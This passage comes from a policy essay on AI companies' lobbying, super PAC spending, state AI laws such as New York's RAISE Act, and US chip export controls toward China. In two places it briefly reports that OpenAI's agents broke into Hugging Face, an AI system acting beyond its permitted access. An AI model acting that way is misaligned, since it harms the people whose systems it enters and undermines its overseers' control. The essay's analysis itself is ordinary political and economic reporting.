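The case for capture is stronger in New York. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors campaigned against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.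 The law remained stricter than California's in one respect, giving companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days.

Large majorities had voted for the original bill, so an investigator could defensibly treat it as representing the public interest. The text then moved towards what the industry wanted, after a campaign that could plausibly have caused the change. But Hochul had a legitimate reason to want the same rules as California, since two different sets would cost companies money without necessarily making anyone safer. Capture is plausible, but proving it would require evidence from her office's meetings.

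OpenAI (2026) supported the finished law in its June 2026 policy agenda, along with SB 53 and a similar bill in Illinois. It also called for a comprehensive federal framework and said that, once one existed, federal law should override state laws on the same risks.

### Overriding the states

OpenAI had earlier been willing to accept preemption in exchange for much less. In March 2025, in comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, it argued that state rules could hinder American competitiveness and national security. According to Abiri, it proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, while Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI's proposal fits Stigler's theory better than it fits the race models, since a voluntary partnership would not restrain its rivals.

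Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban went further than the companies' written requests because it didn't replace state rules with federal safety rules. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed it as too blunt and called for a national transparency standard.

The ban was part of an enormous budget bill, and at least one Republican who had voted for the bill said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. State officials and child-safety groups then campaigned against the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. This fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, since business lost once the subject became prominent. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot override those laws by itself. The companies lobbied for preemption, but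 Congress did not pass it in 2025, so this attempt at capture failed.

### The race with China as an argument

Supporters of the ban often said that state laws would help China, an argument older than any of these bills. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when the Chinese government published its AI plan. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge programme to build artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money. One official later decided that it was a sales pitch.

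In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. His notes for the hearing show that he was also prepared to argue that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh published their warning about talk of a race the same year.

The argument about competition with China then spread to almost every subject. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". A group that Meta funds ran advertisements with a similar message in 2025. The publication Transformer found that OpenAI's comments to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Companies use the rivalry to justify opposite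 policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology abroad.

Abiri accepts that the rivalry is real and asks whether weaker regulation would help the United States win it. He argues that it would help only if a lead would last, the rules seriously slow companies down, and the gain in security outweighs the added danger. He doubts all three, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is good evidence that leads do not last. But a politician could also conclude from it that the United States has no time to spare, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a close rival tempts the leader to cut precautions. Abiri describes a similar temptation in China, where the final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft.

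Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that moving faster can even help a rival. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, which showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own four months later. Companies can also train a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

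There is still a serious case for worrying about a Chinese lead. Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology, and in 2018 he told officials to gain a leading position in its core areas. Many people in the Biden administration feared a Chinese lead, and some of those who shaped its export controls came from research on catastrophic risk, not from companies that would profit. Arbel and Tokson concede that an American lead is worth having, and that it might last if AI systems improved themselves exponentially. They doubt that such improvement will happen, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days.

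China's main AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. That weakens the idea that two countries are racing towards the same goal, though AI can benefit an army even if nobody plans to build superintelligence. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, but it also criticises Anthropic and acknowledges that some people who use the argument believe it.

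The concern about China is therefore often sincere and partly well founded, but it does not justify everything companies have used it to argue for. A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports measures against China that would cost it money. Export controls are a poor test for Anthropic because it buys chips and competes with the Chinese developers who would lose access to them.

### OpenAI asks for national rules

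On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, said the company wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and leave start-ups alone. Such rules would do little to keep out small newcomers, though a company close to the frontier might still struggle with the cost.

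OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national safety rules because AI had begun to speed up its own development. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* notes that OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may prefer one predictable national law to a different law in every state. In May, Axios (2026) had reported Lehane's view that AI companies need light regulation and government contracts, while the government needs their systems. That view is compatible with OpenAI's call for mandatory rules only if the rules are fairly light.

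OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, but the legislature had already passed them, so the endorsements came too late to influence the text. Newsom signed two of them the same day. Some of the bills would also place little burden on OpenAI. Under SB 813, the state will approve organisations that can assess AI risks, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* points out that the law does not require developers to hire them. AB 1864 applies to companies that make synthetic genes. SB 1119 would be a burden, because it requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills in the past and said it had changed its mind because of recent advances in AI.

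The evidence fits the race models and self-regulation research equally well. In that research, companies offer more when the threat of a stricter law grows. OpenAI's worry about its own systems and legislators' worry about OpenAI had both increased. A few days later, Lehane said OpenAI would support several bipartisan proposals in Congress, or "whatever we can get through", which is more flexible than opposing every bill except an ideal one. There is no shift in policy to judge until Congress passes a law. A useful sign will be whether OpenAI defends the audits and reporting duties when legislators negotiate the final text.

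### Permission to cooperate

Companies that agree to slow AI development may be breaking competition law. A court could treat the agreement as a plan to restrict output, and existing legal protections for joint research cover it only partly, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September 2026, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Later that month, a lawsuit over subscribers' interests alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

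OpenAI said publicly that it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, the company's lobbying report for July to September lists antitrust protection for information sharing as one of the subjects it had raised with the government. These can both be true, because such reports list subjects but not what the company asked for, and OpenAI may have thought its current talks were legal while wanting more protection for later ones.

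Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, thought the companies wanted barriers to entry and said their requests sounded like "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for an exemption as a ruse. Some smaller technology companies also feared that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

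Both readings are reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could both reduce danger and raise profits. If rivals all spend less on research, they save money without falling behind one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, companies cannot slow down together unless they can quickly see whether a rival is cheating, and the law may discourage them from sharing that information.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed something narrower, a bill that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Bloomberg reported that legislators had put the proposal into the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The companies' reaction to such a limit would help show their motives. A developer that mainly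 wants to prevent accidents could accept it, along with government supervision and access for smaller developers, while one that wants protection from competition would press for more. The companies' request obviously benefits them but also has a sound legal reason behind it, so it does not so far prove capture.

### What the companies spent

Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) puts its lobbying spending in the third quarter of that year at $50,000 or more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

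| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.97 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.20 | 1.5 |

The second-quarter sums come from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), and Meta's third-quarter sum comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a record in the third quarter. Their reports add up to about $5.8 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted $7.5 million. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026), the difference comes from accounting methods, and the figures are not strictly comparable because Nvidia uses a different method from the other two.

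Higher spending does not prove that a company got what it wanted, as Exame (2026) points out. Some of the spending may also have been defensive. In June 2026 the government stopped Anthropic from launching its Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, and any company in that position would want to talk to officials.

What the companies lobbied for is more informative than how much they spent. The predictions about electricity and data that follow from Stigler's theory held up well. In 2025 OpenAI asked for looser copyright rules, and Anthropic warned that developers might have to move abroad if the country did not meet their energy needs. Public anger about data centres has since made it harder for companies to ask for cheap power, and OpenAI now promises to cover its own energy costs. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the *Financial Times* that the companies were lobbying as much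 for an industrial policy that supports them as against regulation.

### Why companies funded opposite sides

In the 2026 elections, the AI industry financed two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, each gave it $25 million. Public First wants stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

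A safety law would cost some AI companies and investors more than others, so they want different things from the state. A simple version of capture theory, in which an industry wants one thing, does not explain this split. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, some of which depend on free models that strict rules might make scarcer. Anthropic already publishes safety policies and tests its models, so a law requiring these things would cost it little and oblige its rivals to do the same. Anthropic would gain from such a law whether it was worried about a race or about market share.

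Each side accuses the other of self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture. The main duties in SB 53, one of the laws Anthropic supported, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This counts against the usual charge that companies seek regulation to keep out newcomers, though the law could still slow down large rivals that have done less on safety. Leading the Future's supporters say that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and help China. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, sees a simpler motive and told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation, which Public First's budget shows is an exaggeration.

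In a way, OpenAI was on both sides. It supported New York's RAISE Act in June 2026. That same month, the network that its president, Brockman, had funded with his own money helped defeat Alex Bores, one of the law's two authors. Many employees objected after the race, and Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

Grossman and Helpman's model fits a divided industry better than Stigler's does because it lets lobbies bid against each other. When two wealthy lobbies compete for a politician's support, the politician loses less money by following voters' wishes, since refusing one lobby no longer means losing all the industry's contributions.

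### The 2026 elections

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future could claim that it had punished Bores for writing an AI law. However, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation.

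The national totals, from NDTV Profit, look like a success for both networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most expensive of these was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost in a strongly Republican state to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's winners included Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

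The industry's losses probably had more to do with the swing to the Democrats than with AI becoming too prominent for quiet politics. In the closest races, most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had supported them. The cryptocurrency industry's similar results support this explanation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by that industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Three of its four candidates in competitive general-election races lost, and all three were Republicans.

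Other evidence does point to AI. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and two-thirds told an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. These decisions suggest that donors and candidates had noticed the public mood, as Culpepper would expect, even if it decided few seats.

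But his theory is about who wins political fights, and an election is only one step towards a law. An AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded its opponents after the vote. Companies that want no new rules can therefore block a bill with 41 senators, while those that want a national law need 60 and must also get it through the House and past the president.

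## Did governments behave like competitors in a race?

An American president can change export controls on advanced AI chips without a new law, because the Commerce Department already has the authority to allow or block sales. The chip trade is therefore a good test of what an administration wants. Developers train their most capable models on thousands of these chips, and Nvidia designs the best ones. A government that thought it was in a close race would keep those chips from its rival.

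### The controls of 2022

The Biden administration behaved like a competitor in a race in October 2022. It began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, expecting to refuse them, and it also restricted exports of the machines used to make advanced chips. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

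The US chip export controls fit a security race better than ordinary industrial policy. A government following Britain's nineteenth-century example would have sold the chips and withheld only the machines used to make them. Capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the regulated industry, also explains the controls poorly. They went ahead despite Nvidia's commercial interest in the restricted markets, including China, which the company later said had brought in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue.

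Dafoe anticipated such moves in expecting security to outweigh trade, whereas the early models' equations leave them out. Leung deserves more credit, because she had named export controls in 2019.

Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits. In October 2023, Commerce changed the limits to cover them. Its measures against evasion included a new licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies' operations anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then made a weaker chip for China, the H20. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given access to the best chips only to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License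 Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration never enforced it.

### How the policy changed

At first the new administration was stricter, and it blocked H20 sales in April 2025. Feith's *AI American Dream* praises that decision but criticises what followed. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), in March no major technology company had dared to suggest that China should get leading American AI hardware. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump personally, and in July the government allowed H20 sales again.

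Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if China had none. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were offended and told companies not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

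In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025), but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still could not buy. The change was so abrupt that the older and weaker H100 remained, in theory, under export controls.

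The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January. The bureau, which is the part of Commerce that grants export licences, would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. An exporter has to show that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and factories will not divert capacity from them;
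- it will ship no more of the product to China and Macau than half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access;
- an independent American laboratory has tested the chips.

The US government also wanted 25% of the money from chip sales to foreign customers. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the method, a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to those customers. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips when they enter the country.

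The first two conditions protect American buyers more than American security. Nvidia had opposed a provision in the annual defence act that would have made chip companies serve domestic customers first. Congress had just removed that provision, and the rule brought back a milder form. Many legislators wanted to stop the sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports a committee vote of 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block licences. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, compared chip sales to arms sales.

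### A buyer that held back

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved exports of almost 880,000 chips to Chinese companies. Mast's committee published the figures in November. Báo Quảng Ninh (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper, gives the exact total as 879,868 chips under 21 licences. This agrees with the committee's rounded figure of 879,000, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* gives the amounts each buyer sought and the dates of the military listings.

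| Buyer | Chips approved | Chips sought | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 950,000 | No, apart from a brief listing in February |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No, apart from a brief listing in February |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No, apart from a brief listing in February |
| All buyers | 879,868 | More than 3.4 million | |

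Chris McGuire, a former official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the AI chips the US approved for China were for companies with a military designation, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The four companies' combined share was 31%, but when the chips were approved, the Pentagon had formally listed only Tencent, whose share was 17%. It listed the other three in June.

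Licences also do not always lead to shipments. In 2021 the same committee released a list of licences worth almost $103 billion for sales to Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. Commerce replied that such a snapshot showed little about what the companies had received. With the H200, most of the delay was in China. No chips had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

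The Chinese government had not decided whether it wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. Officials had considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but the government had not approved large-scale imports. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

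The sources' estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, for the three months to 25 October, and far less for the quarter before. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold, or the estimate was too high.

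### November 2026

In mid-November the American government closed another route to Nvidia's best chips, which Chinese companies could not buy but could rent in foreign data centres. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reports.

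The day after Commerce released the rule, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Financial Express, 2026). Huang left as chief executive that month, and the board reinstated him 11 days later.

Nvidia then promised to require some cloud companies to use a tool that verifies where its chips are and who is using them. It also said it would support efforts by Congress to limit chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026). Nvidia had long resisted such limits, but by then several bills were before Congress, including one that would require chip makers to track their products. This fits Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's research on self-regulation, which suggests that companies will offer more as a law becomes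 more likely.

### Why sell to a rival, and why refuse to buy?

Selling chips to a rival can make sense even in a race, if the race is long. Suppose imports add 30 units of computing power a year to China's total for three years. Chinese chip makers lose customers as a result and, from the fourth year, produce 20 units a year less than they otherwise would have. After three years China has gained 90 units. Four and a half years later that gain is gone, and from then on China has less computing power than it would have had without the imports.

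The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who expects a decisive breakthrough within three years would withhold the chips, while someone who expects the contest to last decades might sell them. The same calculation implies that a Chinese government expecting a long contest should refuse them. Both governments' actions since December 2025 therefore fit a long contest better than the sprint of 6 to 24 months that Dafoe imagined.

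This is the best defence of the sales, and officials made a version of it at the time. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they thought H200 sales could slow China's push for independence, while the ban on newer chips preserved the American lead. But the plan needed the buyer's cooperation. Lutnick had announced it on television, and Beijing responded by limiting imports. The sales created little dependence and brought the United States only $600 million, a quarter of $2.4 billion.

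The defence also depends on how strong Chinese chip makers already are. Media reports said that the decision rested partly on Huawei's progress. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected that Huawei had made this progress with a chip it obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and that its next one would probably be worse. He had earlier proposed a more careful version of the same strategy in a letter described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He suggested letting American companies sell chips only slightly better than those China could mass-produce, so that they could compete with Huawei without giving China much that it lacked.

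Capture theory offers a simpler explanation, which is that Nvidia wanted the sales and had the president's ear. There is a good deal of evidence for it:

- The policy changed twice in 2025 after Huang lobbied for it.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the licensing bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other departments' objections, The Information reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, repeats the claim but had not verified it.
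- Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and its lawyer, Tim Teter, passed their views on to the government, according to a committee summary of his testimony in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).
- Representative Gregory Meeks has drawn attention to a reported gift of $25 million from Nvidia towards a White House ballroom, months before the approval, according to an opinion article in The Business Times.

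By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this shows that policy shifted towards what the industry wanted and that a company worked hard to bring the shift about. It's unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the Chinese companies' edits. Consulting an industry about a rule is normal, but consulting a rival country's companies through the seller is not. It is harder to show that the sales were against the public interest, because there is a serious case for keeping China dependent. Trump also wanted a trade agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) records that in November 2025 his administration had already suspended, for a year, an extension of the controls to affiliates of listed companies. Nvidia's influence probably decided the timing of the H200 decision, but capture is not proven.

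The remote-access rule counts against the idea that Nvidia controlled the policy. In July the company had said that such a rule could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this unusual wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Race models that treat the United States as one player can't explain why the government approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies and then stopped the same companies from renting them, but Allison and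 Morris's account of rival departments can.

China's restrictions look like List's advice in practice, but they could also come from fear of another embargo. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a trade-research academy, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses", referring to US export controls (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). No friendlier country sells comparable chips, so we can't check whether Beijing would restrict those too. But in July it reportedly let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, and told them to use Chinese chips to run the models. A government protecting an industry would do this, though one that feared an embargo might also make exceptions.

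### Subsidies, shares and permits

American industrial policy for AI began with chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion and a tax credit to help companies build and equip factories in the United States. Supply problems during the pandemic had alarmed both parties. According to Phenomenal World, Biden had also found that Congress, after rejecting much of his social programme, would still approve public spending for national security. Linda Weiss had likewise linked American industrial policy to national security in 2014, although the CHIPS Act subsidised companies far more openly than her account would suggest.

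The grants came with conditions, such as construction and production targets, and barred recipients from greatly expanding advanced production in China for ten years. This resembles South Korea's bargain with its exporters. In August 2025, however, the Trump administration exchanged $8.9 billion in unpaid awards to Intel for about 10% of the company. It also gave up the right to reclaim the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. By Amsden's standard, this weakened the support as a means of discipline, because a government that owns shares loses money if it lets the company fail.

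Security explains the US government's investment in Intel better than speed does. Intel had lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and made worse chips than Taiwan's TSMC, so it was an odd choice for a government that wanted to win quickly. But TSMC's most advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims, and officials who feared a war would want an American producer even if it was behind. Personal politics may also have mattered, since Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks before the deal and then changed his mind after meeting him.

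The government has supported data centres mostly by easing permits and offering federal land, rather than by spending money. In July 2025 Trump ordered faster permits and fewer environmental reviews for large projects, and the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centres. A race theorist would expect a government to give up environmental protection for speed, and Stigler would expect the companies to ask for cheap land and power. The policy fits both predictions, so it can't show which explanation is right. Public spending is also small next to private investment. Phenomenal World puts the 2025 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $320 billion, about eight times the CHIPS Act's factory fund, which was meant to last several years.

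### The government stops a release

In June 2026 the American government suspended the release of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic released a later version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the hold on this family of models lasted at most three months.

The government held back one of its best developers, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues' model implies for a country with a rival close behind. The concern proved reasonable a month later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

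The case is weaker evidence against broader ideas about a security race. Delaying a release need not slow research, since Anthropic could keep improving the model in the meantime. A public model that is good at finding weaknesses in software also helps foreign attackers, so stopping its sale works somewhat like an export control. Leung's account of a government that increases its control over AI companies fits best, but she expected legislation to do much of this. Here, officials intervened in a single case while the president was trying to prevent individual states from regulating AI.

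### Is China racing to general AI?

China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The targets are for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It is unclear how officials will measure this, but the targets concern use rather than building the most capable model.

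This is the kind of policy that David, Ergas and the OECD would have recommended, and it suggests that the government expects the gains from AI to come from adoption. A government that believed the first general AI would decide everything would be unlikely to leave useful training chips in Hong Kong. Other evidence supports this reading. Xi has tried to cool AI investment for fear of excess capacity, according to Phenomenal World, and many new Chinese data centres stand partly idle. Phenomenal World puts expected Chinese spending on AI in 2025 at $98 billion, less than a third of what the four American companies were spending.

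Some evidence supports the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase can mean either human-level AI or AI with many uses, such as a chatbot. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba explicitly name artificial general intelligence as a goal. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, bought them through intermediaries and paid about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers. In October Reuters reported that three of them had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export controls allow.

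These facts are consistent if China's companies are in a race and its government is mainly building an industry, though Beijing's exception for training chips suggests that it does not want to abandon the frontier. Secret military work, which the State Council would not describe in a plan for economic growth, could change this assessment. The public evidence strongly supports the claim that the Chinese state wants to be a leading AI power, but only weakly supports the claim that it is racing to general AI.

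### Everyone else

Two-player models leave out the European Union, which has tried to lead in regulation. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to begin in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027, and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. Askell and colleagues thought competition between countries might lower standards, and this delay looks like an example. European officials were worried about falling behind, and in 2025 more than 40 chief executives had asked for a two-year pause.

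The delay was also partly administrative, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The EU kept the duties that had applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It eased the burden on ordinary users of AI more than on the frontier developers whom the race models describe. The delay is therefore decent evidence that the EU was competing for business, but poor evidence of a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk.

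Smaller powers have mostly tried to avoid dependence, which they call "sovereign AI". According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), Vietnam supports a national company, FPT, and research on models in its own language, but also welcomes foreign partners. India is selling other countries the digital public infrastructure it built at home. Britain funds computing power and research but doesn't link them to public purchases that could give its companies customers. None of these countries could win a race to general AI, so in a model with a single prize they would have no reason to spend anything. Research on national innovation systems identifies several reasons to spend, such as local skills and bargaining power with foreign suppliers.

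Middle powers also affect the contest between the large ones. Chinese companies rented computing power in Malaysia and Singapore, so the rule of November 2026 requires licences for many chip exports to those countries and to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts chips for companies with American headquarters that report how the chips are used. The rule reduces the risk that chips will end up in Chinese hands, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, as an industrial policy would.

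Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, argue that "geopolitical innovation race" describes the contest better than "arms race". States in an arms race pile up weapons against each other, while states in an innovation race compete for the lead in a technology with both civilian and military uses, and companies do much of the work. The term suits the chip trade well because it explains why a government would care about Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as well as China's military power. But it is no better than "arms race" at predicting when a state will sell and when it will refuse.

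Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reject the race model and compare AI to a stag hunt. Hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone does best if they all hunt the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should go after a rabbit. This captures the role of mistrust, and Beijing's refusal of American chips could be seen as choosing the rabbit. However, the United States offered the chips to keep China dependent, so the offer was hardly an invitation to cooperate.

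### Which predictions came true?

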